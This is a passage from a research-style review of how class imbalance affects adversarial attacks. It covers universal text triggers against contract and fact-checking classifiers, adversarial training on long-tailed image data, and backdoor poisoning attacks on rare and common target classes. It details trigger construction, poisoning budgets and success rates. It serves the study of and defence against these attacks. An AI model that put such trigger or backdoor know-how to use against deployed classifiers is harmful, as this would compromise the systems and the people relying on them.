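The two classes are about equally hard to target once the detector's existing errors are taken into account. With a three-token trigger, the detector classified 42% of unfair clauses as fair and only 30% of fair clauses as unfair, which makes "unfair", the rare class, look like the harder label to force. But the detector already classified about 20% of unfair clauses as fair without any trigger, and correcting for this removes the difference.

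Fair clauses should have a head start of about 2.1 points under the log-frequency rule. With that head start, the invented two-class model from earlier would give gains of 0.48 towards the rare class and 0.84 towards the common one. The detector shows no such gap, even with the weak three-token triggers.

The meaning of the added words may have cancelled out the head start. A clause is usually unfair because it contains something unfair, such as a term that frees the platform from liability. An attacker who can only add words can insert such a term but can't remove one. The shortest trigger aimed at the unfair class is a phrase about not being liable, so some of the altered clauses may really have become unfair. The triggers aimed at the fair class are mostly courtroom vocabulary, which has little to do with whether a clause is fair.

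A similar problem affects fact-checking models, which classify evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or doing neither. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, put single-word triggers in front of claims. Triggers meant to turn "supported" into "refuted" lowered F1 from 0.94 to 0.06 on average, while those for the opposite direction lowered it only from 0.85 to 0.75. Many of the strongest triggers were negations, which make a true claim false, so the model's new answer was often correct. When the search also had to preserve the claim's meaning, F1 in the first direction fell only to 0.70.

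The contract study therefore gives some evidence that rare targets aren't always hard to reach, but it can't show how much the imbalance mattered. Testing that would require two detectors trained on equal amounts of text. The training set has about 877 unfair clauses, enough for a balanced set of about 1,750 clauses, which could be compared with a set of the same size in the original proportions. If the head start matters, the unfair class should be easier to reach in the detector trained on the balanced set.

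### Why the attack was weaker than earlier ones

Xu and colleagues note that Wallace and colleagues reduced accuracy to 1%, while their own attack reduced it only to about 10%. They suggest that the class imbalance and the fairly small dataset might be responsible. Their experiments can't test either explanation, because they used one dataset and one detector and didn't vary the class sizes or the amount of training data.

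The comparison is also doubtful, because the 1% appears to come from the entailment pairs in Wallace and colleagues' sentence-pair test, a different task with different models. On film reviews, even their ten-word trigger left accuracy on positive reviews at 13%.

Two other studies attacked classifiers trained on the same collection of film reviews, which is roughly balanced. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) used Wallace and colleagues' method as a baseline for its own, more natural-sounding triggers. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) used the same method to test a defence. The table compares the accuracy that remained under attack in these two studies, the contract study, and the study by Arockiaraj and colleagues, who also worked with film reviews. It lists the more vulnerable class first.

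| Study | Data | Trigger length | More vulnerable class | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Film reviews | 2 | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| Song and colleagues | Film reviews | 8 | 2.9% | 15.5% |
| Arockiaraj and colleagues | Film reviews | 3 | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Wallace and colleagues | Film reviews | 3 | 23.6% | 29.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Contract clauses | 8 | 9.0% | 13.9% |

The four film-review results range from 0.2% to 29.1%, so a figure of about 10% needs no special explanation. The results depend on the model and on which words an attacker may use. Wallace and colleagues and Song and colleagues banned sentiment words, while the strongest triggers in Arockiaraj and colleagues' study consist of such words.

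The gap between classes also varies even when the classes are balanced. It is 5 points in the contract study, compared with 1 point for Arockiaraj and colleagues and 13 for Song and colleagues. On the sentence pairs, an eight-word trigger from Song and colleagues' baseline reduced accuracy to 0% on two of the three classes and to 23% on contradictions.

### Words chosen by counting

Xu and colleagues also tried an attack that needs only the training data. They looked for words that are especially common in fair clauses and inserted the top eight into unfair ones. They compared two ways of ranking the words.

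Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more likely a label becomes once we know that a word is present:

PMI(word, label) = log [P(label | word) / P(label)]

This overrates very rare words, since a word that occurs once always has a perfect association with some label. Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies the same quantity by how often the word and the label occur together:

LMI(word, label) = P(word, label) × log [P(label | word) / P(label)]

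*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah et al., 2019) uses LMI to find phrases that are both frequent and strongly associated with a label.

Suppose a collection of contracts has 100,000 words, 90,000 of them in fair clauses. One word occurs three times, always in fair clauses. Another occurs 1,000 times, 970 of them in fair clauses. With natural logarithms, their scores for the label "fair" are:

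| Word | P(fair given word) | PMI | P(word, fair) | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 100% | 0.105 | 0.00003 | 0.000003 |
| Frequent | 97% | 0.075 | 0.0097 | 0.00073 |

PMI ranks the sparse word first, although three occurrences provide almost no evidence. LMI gives the frequent word a score about 230 times as high.

Class imbalance makes this weakness of PMI worse when the target is the common class. If a word unrelated to fairness occurs three times, independently, there is a 73% chance that all three occurrences fall in fair clauses, which gives the word the highest possible PMI for that label. The chance that all three fall in unfair clauses is only 0.1%, so a top score for the rare label is much better evidence of a real association.

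The eight words with the highest PMI lowered accuracy on unfair clauses from 80% to about 76%, and the eight with the highest LMI lowered it to about 60%. The PMI words include the name of a city, while the LMI words are ordinary contract vocabulary. Xu and colleagues report no test with random words, but the PMI words probably carry little information about fairness, so their effect is a rough estimate of what eight random words would do.

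PMI had worked much better for Wallace and colleagues, whose dataset has three classes of almost equal size. Adding one of the words most associated with contradiction cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89% to between 1% and 4%. With three equal classes, a word that is unrelated to the labels and occurs three times has a 4% chance of appearing only in a given class. The more even classes may therefore have helped, although that dataset also has unusually strong links between single words and labels.

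LMI has its own weakness, because a word can score highly just by being frequent. *AmbiFC* (2021), a paper on fact-checking data, found such cases among its top-ranked word pairs. This may be one reason the LMI words did much less damage than the eight-token triggers from the full search. Still, the damage they did shows that leaked training data can help an attacker who has no access to the model. Xu and colleagues chose words only for the fair label, so we don't know whether LMI words would work better or worse against the rare class.

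### More recent tests

No 2025 or 2026 study of text triggers appears to have varied class sizes in the training data while keeping everything else the same. In *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026), one short suffix per dataset changed a current commercial model's answer on 43% of new documents, but every attack went from "yes" to "no".

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, come closer, with a "class-imbalance sweep" on detectors of toxic comments. However, they altered each comment separately instead of using a universal trigger, and the sweep changes only the test set. They switched off the two parts of a network that contributed most to its errors under attack, then measured how much accuracy fell on unaltered comments. For one detector, accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points when 10% of the test comments were toxic and by 36.9 points when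 90% were. The network was the same each time, so the difference came entirely from the mix of test comments.

Defences against text triggers have the same gap. Arockiaraj and colleagues retrained a film-review classifier on triggers and raised its accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%. Le and colleagues plant decoy words. They choose a few for each class, add them to training examples from the other classes and relabel those examples, so that an attacker's search tends to find the decoys. A second network then flags inputs that contain them. In most tests on four balanced datasets, this caught up to 99% of attacks with a false alarm rate below 2%, but it worked much less well when the attacker had access to the second network.

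On imbalanced data, the decoys would also change the relative sizes of the classes. If Le and colleagues' method relabelled a tenth of the fair clauses in the contract training set, it would add about 750 examples to the roughly 877 in the unfair class, and fair clauses with decoy words would then make up nearly half of that class. The fair class would gain only about 90 examples. The defence might make the detector more likely to call ordinary clauses unfair, or it might partly correct the original imbalance.

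## Adversarial training on long-tailed image sets

In the medical studies, the defenders made a few universal perturbations in advance and retrained the network on them. Standard adversarial training repeatedly attacks the current model, making a new perturbation for each training image, and then adjusts the model to classify the attacked images correctly. Class imbalance affects both steps, because a model that favours its common classes also shapes the attacks it learns from.

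The usual attack is untargeted projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes each pixel in small steps, in whichever direction raises the loss for the correct class, and trims any total change above 8 brightness levels out of 255, unless stated otherwise. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the same share under attack.

### Where the training attacks lead

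Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and on a long-tailed version of it. During training, they recorded how the network classified the attacked images. Its predictions were spread evenly over all ten classes when the classes were equal in size, but with long-tailed data it classified most attacked images as one of the common classes, whatever their true class. The paper shows the distribution in a bar chart and gives no percentages.

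The make-up of the training set partly explains this. At an imbalance ratio of 50, which Li and colleagues use in most of their experiments, the three largest classes hold 74% of the images and the four smallest hold 6%. Even a model that resisted every attack would put 74% of the attacked training images in those three classes. The model's bias toward common classes should also make them the easiest wrong answers for most images, so the model gets little training in rejecting false signs of a rare class.

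Wu and colleagues had already measured accuracy for each class after adversarial training on long-tailed CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was lower for rarer classes, and clean accuracy fell more steeply from common to rare classes than it did without adversarial training. The common classes were more robust than in a network trained on the full balanced dataset. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias towards predicting common classes, which makes it harder for an attack to get their images misclassified. Even cats, a weak class in balanced data, did better when they outnumbered six other classes.

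### Adjusting the scores

RoBal, the defence that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2021, first changes how the network's last layer scores each class. Apart from a constant, an ordinary class score is the product of the length of the class's weight vector, the length of the image's feature vector and the cosine of the angle between them. Rare classes tend to have shorter weight vectors, which lowers their scores, and successful attacks tend to lengthen the feature vector. RoBal removes both lengths and keeps only the cosine, multiplied by a constant *s*.

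It then sets a margin for each pair of classes. In training, the cosine for the correct class *y* should exceed the cosine for another class *i* by

margin = [b · ln(nᵢ/n_y) + c · ln(n_y/n_min)] / s + m

where n is the number of training images in a class and n_min is the size of the smallest class. The term with *b* is the log-frequency adjustment described earlier. On its own it asks very little of common-class images, so the term with *c* gives some of the margin back to them, and *m* is the same for everyone. With typical settings (b = 1.5, c = 0.3, s = 10, m = 0.1) and a ratio of 50, an image from the smallest class has to beat the largest class by 0.69. An image from the largest class may fall 0.37 short of the smallest class. At test time the margins disappear and the highest cosine wins, so the smallest class has gained room at the expense of the largest.

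RoBal can instead train with one margin for all classes and apply the log-frequency correction at test time. Both versions reached about 75% clean accuracy and about 31% robust accuracy. RoBal also penalises the model for giving different outputs for an image and its attacked copy.

The 2021 results are now mainly of historical interest. On a large network at an imbalance ratio of 50, RoBal raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 74.5% and robust accuracy from 28.2% to 32.0%. Without adversarial training, the same network had 77.2% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

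These robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, because PGD can make a defence look better than it is. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which depends on the model's probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by a large number brings the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the gradient vanishes. Dividing them by a large number makes all the probabilities nearly equal, so the attack pushes every image of a class in the same direction. Neither change affects the ranking of the classes, so neither makes the model more robust. One rebalancing method that Wu and colleagues tested, which shrinks the weights of common classes, had a robust accuracy of 39.1% under PGD and 28.2% under AutoAttack.

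RoBal itself has a milder form of this problem. When Li and colleagues multiplied its scores by ten while computing the attack, its robust accuracy under PGD dropped from 38.5% to 33.5%.

Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, took RoBal apart and added its components to plain adversarial training one by one. Their results for ResNet-18 at a ratio of 50, in per cent, were:

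| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 54.9 | 28.1 | 26.8 |
| With log-frequency adjustment (AT-BSL) | 70.2 | 31.9 | 29.5 |
| Also with cosine scores | 72.0 | 34.7 | 28.4 |
| Also with the penalty for differing outputs | 69.3 | 34.9 | 28.6 |
| Complete RoBal | 70.3 | 35.9 | 29.5 |

The log-frequency adjustment alone does as well as the complete method and takes about half the training time. Cosine scores improve the result under PGD but worsen it under AutoAttack, as one would expect if they mostly hinder the gradient. Yue and colleagues call the simplified method AT-BSL, for adversarial training with balanced softmax loss. The loss is

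loss = −ln [ n_y · exp(z_y) / Σ nᵢ · exp(zᵢ) ]

where z is a class score. Multiplying exp(z) by n is the same as adding ln n to the score, so this is the score adjustment described earlier, with a multiplier of one.

### Changing the attacks used in training

AT-BSL leaves the attack itself alone. Li and colleagues tried to change it, so that the attacked images would spread over all classes. In each pass through the data, their method, REAT, counts how many attacked images the model assigned to each class. It converts each count *n* into an "effective number", which grows more slowly as the count rises because new attacks increasingly resemble old ones:

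effective number = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), with β = (N − 1)/N

Here N is the number of training images in the class. In the next pass, the attack's loss for each class gets a weight inversely proportional to the class's effective number. A class with 5,000 images that received 5,000 attacked images has an effective number of about 3,160, while a class with 100 images that received ten attacked images has an effective number of about 9.6. The smaller class therefore gets a weight about 330 times as large.

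Li and colleagues report that the weighting, combined with a loss designed for long-tailed data, multiplied the number of attacked images classified into rare classes by five. The weighting's contribution to this increase is doubtful. If the weight applies to the image's true class, as in the loss the method builds on, it only multiplies that image's loss by a positive number. PGD uses only whether the loss rises or falls with each pixel, not by how much, so the attack should take the same steps with or without the weight.

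The measured benefit is also small. At an imbalance ratio of 50, adversarial training with the balanced softmax loss (AT-BSL) had a robust accuracy of 31.2% under AutoAttack. REAT's weighting raised this to 31.7%, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points. Adding REAT's other component, which pulls the features of each rare class together and away from those of other classes, raised it to 32.1%. When Yue and colleagues retrained REAT for as long as their own method, it did about as well as AT-BSL alone.

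RobustLT, which Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, developed as an addition to other defences, changes the size of the training attacks instead. Rare classes face larger perturbations and common classes smaller ones:

limit for a class = usual limit × [1 − α + α · √(ln K) / average of √(ln K)]

K is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the given class. The average is taken over all training images, so the mean limit stays the same. When the largest class is 50 times the size of the smallest and α = 0.3, as in the paper, the largest class trains against changes of 5.6 brightness levels and the smallest against 12.9. Training a class against larger changes moves the model's boundary away from that class's images and towards the common classes.

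All limits start at zero and grow to full size, which takes the first 80% of training in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments. Zhang and colleagues want the attacks to change gradually because their upper bound on the model's error under attack grows when the attacked images shift a lot from one step to the next. Raising α too far reduces robustness again.

For a simple linear model with two classes, they prove that a suitable pair of limits removes the effect of imbalance entirely, provided the classes are far enough apart for their imbalance ratio. In the invented classifier from earlier, whose class means are four standard deviations apart, this condition can hold only up to a ratio of about 7 to 1, far below the example's 99 to 1. Severe imbalance may therefore require correcting the scores as well.

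### Too few images, and weak classes that are not rare

Adversarial training tends to overfit. Robust accuracy on new images peaks partway through training and then declines. For AT-BSL on ResNet-18, it peaked at 31.8% and ended at 27.0%. RoBal had seemed not to overfit, but Yue and colleagues found that its published code cut the learning rate almost to zero near the end, so the network stopped changing. With the schedule described in its paper, RoBal overfit too.

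Yue and colleagues then altered the training images before attacking them. One method, RandAugment, picks changes at random from a list of 14, such as rotations and shifts in colour. With it, robust accuracy peaked at 34.2% during training and ended at 33.4%. The higher peak was a surprise, because earlier work on balanced data had found that such alterations slow the decline after the peak without raising the peak itself. Almost none of the alterations helped when used alone. The benefit grew as the list got longer, even though three of the alterations did harm individually, and they conclude that the variety of the images matters.

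On a larger network, AT-BSL with a similar method called AutoAugment had a robust accuracy of 37.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 30.5% for RoBal. Nearly every class improved, most noticeably the five smallest. More variety can apparently make up for some of the shortage of examples.

Li and colleagues tried to separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of having too few images. They trained a network on a balanced set with the same total number of images as the long-tailed one. At an imbalance ratio of 50, robust accuracy was 37.8% with the balanced set, compared with 31.2% with the long-tailed set and the balanced softmax loss. They conclude that imbalance does more harm than a lack of data. However, the balanced set has about 1,400 images in every class, while the smallest long-tailed class has 100, so the rare classes differ in both their number of images and their share of the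 data. Since the loss had already corrected for class frequencies, much of the remaining gap may come from the lack of images in the rare classes.

Cats were still the least robust class under AT-BSL, although six classes had fewer images. As mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues therefore base their correction on the loss of each class instead of its size. Their two-stage method, TAET, begins with the ordinary loss to get accuracy up quickly. It then switches to adversarial training with a weighted sum of three terms:

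- the average of the class losses, in which every class counts equally whatever its size
- the average squared distance of each class loss from that mean
- the sum of the squared shares that the classes have in the total loss.

If two classes have losses of 1 and 3, the terms are 2, 1 and 0.625. If both losses are 2, the terms are 2, 0 and 0.5. The last two terms therefore penalize differences in loss between classes. Wang and colleagues call the last term a "rare class emphasis" loss, but its formula doesn't include class sizes.

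They also propose balanced robustness, the average of the individual classes' robust accuracies. On a test set with equally sized classes, such as CIFAR-10's standard one, it equals ordinary robust accuracy. The two can differ on uneven test sets like the skin-lesion images.

### Common and rare classes compared

Zhang and colleagues tested all of these methods on the same large network, with and without RobustLT. The table gives their results, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 100. Each arrow points from the original method's result to the result with RobustLT. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming test classes of equal size, and does not appear in the paper.

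| Method | Clean, all classes | Clean, eight smaller classes | Robust, all classes | Robust, eight smaller classes | Robust, two largest classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.0 → 53.1 | 40.5 → 42.1 | 25.2 → 27.2 | 10.9 → 13.7 | 82 → 81 |
| RoBal | 69.4 → 68.7 | 63.2 → 63.1 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 18.5 → 26.9 | 71 → 65 |
| REAT | 64.9 → 67.7 | 57.4 → 61.4 | 26.3 → 30.6 | 14.3 → 21.2 | 74 → 68 |
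| AT-BSL with AutoAugment | 75.1 → 73.5 | 70.6 → 68.9 | 34.9 → 39.3 | 26.4 → 32.3 | 69 → 67 |
| TAET | 57.9 → 62.0 | 51.9 → 57.1 | 27.8 → 30.6 | 20.3 → 24.5 | 58 → 55 |

The attack here is PGD, which probably makes RoBal look more robust than it is. "Smaller" is also a loose description, since one of the eight classes has about 1,800 training images. Zhang and colleagues call all eight "tail" classes.

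RobustLT raised robust accuracy on the smaller classes by 3 to 8 percentage points for every method. Plain adversarial training with RobustLT still reached only 13.7% on these classes, so changing the attack size doesn't replace correcting the loss. At an imbalance ratio of 50, adding RobustLT to AT-BSL raised robust accuracy over all classes from 34.6% to 37.5% under AutoAttack.

TAET does worse than AT-BSL in this comparison, although Wang and colleagues report that it outperforms existing defences. The AutoAugment images may explain some of the difference. Most attacks still succeed against even the better methods, especially when there are more classes. On a hundred-class dataset with an imbalance ratio of only 10, Yue and colleagues reached 21.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

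Rebalancing makes the common classes less robust to attack, with little change in their clean accuracy. By the same calculation, plain adversarial training and AT-BSL both recognise about 93% of unaltered images from the two largest classes. Under attack, the figures fall to 82% for plain adversarial training and 69% for AT-BSL.

### Whether a protected rare class is easier to reach

The robust accuracy of a rare class measures only how well its own images resist attack. RoBal, AT-BSL and RobustLT all protect those images by moving the decision boundary towards the common classes. This could make it easier for an attack to push other images into the rare class, as rebalancing did in the invented classifier.

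The closest available measurement is from Li and colleagues, who recorded how models classified attacked images. Models trained with RoBal assigned more of these images to rare classes, and fewer to medium-sized ones, than models trained with REAT. On the hundred-class dataset, RoBal's predictions also leaned towards the rare classes, while REAT's stayed balanced. This suggests that a strong correction for class imbalance can cause more attacked images to be classified as rare classes.

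This evidence isn't conclusive, because the counts include rare-class images that the model still classified correctly under attack. A defence that protects those images better would raise the count even if the predictions for all other images stayed the same. The attacks were also untargeted, so they show which wrong classes were easiest to reach but not which ones an attacker could force.

The drop in robustness for the two largest classes is consistent with attacks pushing images into the smaller classes more easily. Under attack, AT-BSL misclassifies 31% of the images from the two largest classes, compared with 18% for plain adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues don't report which classes these images end up in, and some may move from one large class to the other.

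These figures put an upper bound on what a universal perturbation could achieve. An attack on a single image can choose any change within the size limit, including the one a universal attacker would add to every image. If the best attack on each image can make the model misclassify only 31% of the images from the two largest classes, then no universal perturbation of the same size can make the model assign more than 31% of them to a rare class. The true upper bound is somewhat higher because PGD doesn't find every successful change.

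AutoAttack defeated the undefended network on every image, so without adversarial training there is no useful upper limit on attack success. Adversarial training therefore protects common-class images from being mistaken for a rare class, though rebalancing may remove some of that protection. The limit is much looser for images from the eight smaller classes, because AT-BSL misclassifies 74% of them under attack.

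Testing directly whether rebalancing makes it easier for attacks to get images misclassified as rare classes would require few new tools. AutoAttack already tries several target classes for each image, but its reported score counts only whether any attempt succeeded. Experimenters could also record the success rate for each pair of source and target classes before and after rebalancing. They could then create a universal perturbation for each target class and compare its success rates with those for the same pairs.

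## Backdoors aimed at common and at rare classes

A backdoor attacker tampers with training, so class sizes can affect the attack differently than they affect a universal perturbation. Pang and colleagues aimed several backdoors at common, medium-sized and rare classes. The attacks that relabelled images worked about equally well on all three groups. The attacks that kept every label correct did much worse on the rare classes of one dataset, but one of these attacks still worked well on the rare classes of another.

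### Five attacks on long-tailed photographs

Pang and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 down to an imbalance ratio of 50 and CIFAR-100 to a ratio of 10, then trained ResNet-18 networks on them. They divided the classes by size into common, medium and rare groups, which contain three, three and four classes respectively on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 averages are consistent only if each of the ten classes served as the target and the success rate excludes images already in the target class, which makes the baseline low.

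Three of the attacks use dirty labels. WaNet warps the image slightly, and the input-aware attack uses a second network to make a different trigger for each image. D2AO, which Pang and colleagues propose, also makes a trigger for each image. The other two use clean labels. The label-consistent attack described earlier puts small checkerboards in the corners of distorted images, and the sinusoidal attack adds a wave pattern to the whole image. All five try to make the model classify images from every other class as the target class, whereas the attacks that Lin and colleagues study make it classify images from rare classes as a common one.

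The models attacked by the four existing methods were trained with CUDA, which rebalances training by altering a class's images more strongly when the model classifies them well and less strongly when it doesn't. The models were still considerably biased towards common classes. The CIFAR-10 networks with a WaNet backdoor recognised about 93% of clean images from common classes and 63% to 65% of those from rare ones.

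The table gives the success rate in per cent by size of the target class:

| Attack | Labels | CIFAR-10: common | Medium | Rare | CIFAR-100: common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Dirty | 95.1 | 95.8 | 96.6 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| Input-aware | Dirty | 93.5 | 92.3 | 93.9 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| D2AO | Dirty | 96.7 | 97.5 | 96.9 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Label-consistent | Clean | 86.7 | 94.8 | 33.7 | 41.0 | 46.6 | 4.6 |
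| Sinusoidal | Clean | 90.8 | 84.6 | 41.4 | 95.5 | 92.2 | 90.1 |

For the dirty-label attacks, the rates for common and rare targets differ by less than 2 percentage points on both datasets. Pang and colleagues highlight WaNet's slightly better result on rare targets, but they don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

The two groups of attacks differ in the attacker's control over training as well as in the labels. The dirty-label attackers here run the whole training, and in two of the attacks they train the trigger generator together with the model. The clean-label attackers only supply tampered images.

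### Counting the poisoned images

Pang and colleagues attribute the results to the number of poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, their clean-label attacks poisoned half of the target class, so a small class had few poisoned images. Their dirty-label attacks put the trigger on 10% of all training images, regardless of the target class.

The counts below assume that the largest class kept all its 5,000 images and that class sizes shrink by a constant factor from one class to the next, which gives about 14,000 images in total. The last column gives the share of images labelled as the target class that carry the trigger in a dirty-label attack.

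| Target class | Images before poisoning | Poisoned, clean-label | Poisoned, dirty-label | Triggered share, dirty-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,400 | 24% |
| Fifth largest | 879 | 440 | 1,400 | 64% |
| Smallest | 100 | 50 | 1,400 | 94% |

The clean-label attacker has more poisoned images than the dirty-label attacker for the largest class, but 28 times fewer for the smallest. With dirty labels, the model learns about the smallest class mostly from triggered images, and Pang and colleagues suggest that this makes the link between trigger and target easier to learn.

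The number of poisoned images explains the results for the medium classes less well. The label-consistent attack succeeded more often on them than on the common classes, although the common classes had almost four times as many poisoned images on average. Perhaps an attack needs a certain number of poisoned images and gains little from more. The four rare classes had between 50 and 184 each and the medium classes had at least 285, so the number needed could be in the low hundreds for these two triggers.

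The model also learns more about the trigger from a poisoned image with a false label than from one with a correct label. *Wicked Oddities* explains that in a dirty-label attack the poisoned images come from other classes and look unlike the target class, so the trigger is the best clue to their label. With correct labels, the model can classify the images without the trigger. The two attacks would therefore differ even with equal numbers of poisoned images.

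Random selection also gives the dirty-label attacker many more images from some source classes than from others. Of the 1,400 triggered images, about 500 come from the largest class and 10 from the smallest. Pang and colleagues expected this to make rare-class images hard to move to the target class, but their results with CUDA show little sign of it. When WaNet targeted common classes, it moved 95.7% of images from rare classes and 93.4% of images from other common classes. For the input-aware attack, the corresponding figures were 92.3% and 94.4%. A trigger that the model learns from one class evidently works on others.

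### The sinusoidal attack on CIFAR-100

Clean-label attacks on the rare classes of CIFAR-100 can succeed with fewer than 200 poisoned images. The largest class there has 500 images and the smallest has 50. Pang and colleagues poisoned 80% of the target class, or 40 to 86 images for a rare target. The sinusoidal attack succeeded 90.1% of the time, compared with 41.4% on CIFAR-10, where it had more poisoned images.

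Pang and colleagues doubled the strength of the waves, poisoned a larger share of the class and used a lower imbalance ratio all at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most. They chose the stronger settings to make the attack succeed. The result shows that a clean-label attack can reach a rare class, but we can learn little from it about how the same attack would perform on both datasets.

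The label-consistent attack is a better comparison because it also poisoned 80% of the target class on CIFAR-100. It succeeded only 4.6% of the time. Both attacks poisoned the same number of images in the same classes, so the gap of 85 percentage points must come from the triggers and the way the attacks prepare the images. One possible reason is that cropping or rotating an image can remove checkerboards from its corners but leaves most of a pattern that covers the whole image.

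*Wicked Oddities* also reports a successful attack with few images. It combined the *Narcissus* attack, which optimises the trigger, with different ways of choosing which images to poison, and each version poisoned 25 of the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class. The success rate was 13% with images that were easy to recognise, 56% with random ones and 90% with outliers. The 50 images available for poisoning in the smallest class of the long-tailed CIFAR-10 are therefore not always too few, though an attacker who targets that class has only 100 images to choose from.

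### Other networks and images

For a 2026 workshop version of the paper, Pang and colleagues added tests on a different type of network, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They also attacked a network trained on a long-tailed set of ten ImageNet classes.

| Setting | Attack | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 94.7 | 95.5 | 96.1 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Input-aware | 95.5 | 97.3 | 95.7 |
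| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Label-consistent | 18.1 | 29.1 | 0.5 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Sinusoidal | 56.1 | 31.2 | 3.6 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | WaNet | 30.4 | 35.2 | 17.8 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Input-aware | 91.8 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Sinusoidal | 84.7 | 48.2 | 6.2 |

On the transformer, the clean-label attacks almost never succeeded against rare classes, but they also became much weaker against common ones. For common targets, the label-consistent attack's success rate fell from 86.7% on ResNet-18 to 18.1% on the transformer, although the attack could still poison thousands of images. The transformer's pretraining may be responsible. It recognised over 80% of clean images from rare classes, compared with roughly 60% to 70% for ResNet-18. A model that already recognises the poisoned images relies less on the trigger to classify them, whatever the size of the class.

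WaNet on ImageNet was the only case in which a dirty-label attack did clearly worse on rare targets, succeeding 18% of the time rather than 30%. Its success was low for every target, though, and Pang and colleagues say that it struggles with complex images. The figures also appear to rest on one target class for each size group, so the difference may reflect the particular classes chosen. The other two dirty-label attacks on ImageNet, input-aware and D2AO, reached the rare target about 99% of the time.

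The new version also regroups the CIFAR-10 classes, so that only two count as common and five as rare. The overall pattern is the same, but some totals in the new table are wrong. For rare targets, the table lists WaNet's overall success rate as 95.2%, but the average can't be that low when the rates for the three groups of source classes lie between 97.2% and 98.4%. The results for the original grouping are more reliable, since their totals add up.

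### Correcting the class scores

Pang and colleagues repeated the experiments with Menon and colleagues' score adjustment added to the augmentation. The adjustment considerably raised clean accuracy on the rare CIFAR-10 classes, for example from about 65% to 83% in networks with the input-aware backdoor. The results are the same in both versions of the paper. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10, with each arrow pointing from the rate without the adjustment to the rate with it.

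| Attack | Common targets | Medium targets | Rare targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 95.1 → 92.2 | 95.8 → 96.2 | 96.6 → 98.1 |
| Input-aware | 93.5 → 74.8 | 92.3 → 91.0 | 93.9 → 97.5 |
| D2AO | 96.7 → 96.2 | 97.5 → 96.2 | 96.9 → 96.3 |
| Label-consistent | 86.7 → 85.7 | 94.8 → 93.6 | 33.7 → 31.2 |
| Sinusoidal | 90.8 → 90.5 | 84.6 → 92.8 | 41.4 → 72.8 |

With the adjustment, the input-aware attack found rare classes much easier to reach than common ones. The arithmetic of the adjustment can explain this. During training, the largest class gets a bonus 3.9 points higher than the smallest. Suppose training continues until the target's score on a triggered image, bonus included, is 5 points ahead of the score for the image's true class. At test time the bonuses disappear, and the lead becomes

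lead = 5 + ln(size of source class / size of target class)

The lead grows to 8.9 points when the image comes from the largest class and the target is the smallest class, and shrinks to 1.1 in the opposite direction. This assumes the adjustment uses the class sizes before poisoning. The adjustment overcorrects because the relabelled images had already removed the handicap for triggered inputs.

The input-aware attack succeeded more often when it aimed at rare classes than at common ones, whichever group the source images came from. With a common target, it sent 89% of images from other common classes, 80% from medium classes and 64% from rare classes to the target class. With a rare target, the figures were 99.6%, 98.4% and 94.5%. WaNet showed a weaker form of this pattern, and D2AO's success rates hardly changed.

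The shortage of poisoned images explains the sinusoidal attack's results less well. Its success on rare targets rose from 41.4% to 72.8% although the number of poisoned images stayed the same. Its earlier failure was therefore probably due in part to the network's bias against rare classes, which a weakly learned trigger could not overcome. The label-consistent attack did not improve, so its main obstacle may have been the shortage of poisoned images or the difficulty of learning its trigger.

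On CIFAR-100, where the bonuses differ by at most 2.3 points, the adjustment changed the dirty-label results by no more than 2 percentage points. For rare target classes, the sinusoidal attack succeeded 92.1% of the time and the label-consistent attack 1.5%.

Pang and colleagues didn't report how the attacks performed against networks trained without rebalancing, so their results can't show how much CUDA helped or hindered attacks on rare classes.

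### Traffic signs

*Wicked Oddities* tested a clean-label attack on GTSRB, a German traffic sign dataset with 43 classes of naturally uneven size. The paper mentions no correction for the imbalance. It ranked the classes by size, chose the 1st, 14th, 28th and 43rd as targets, and poisoned 10% of each with a sinusoidal trigger.

| Images in the target class | Poisoned | Success, random images | Success, outliers |
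|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | 48.1% | 57.1% |
| 900 | 90 | 43.9% | 44.7% |
| 300 | 30 | 1.7% | 24.4% |
| 150 | 15 | 16.3% | 27.8% |

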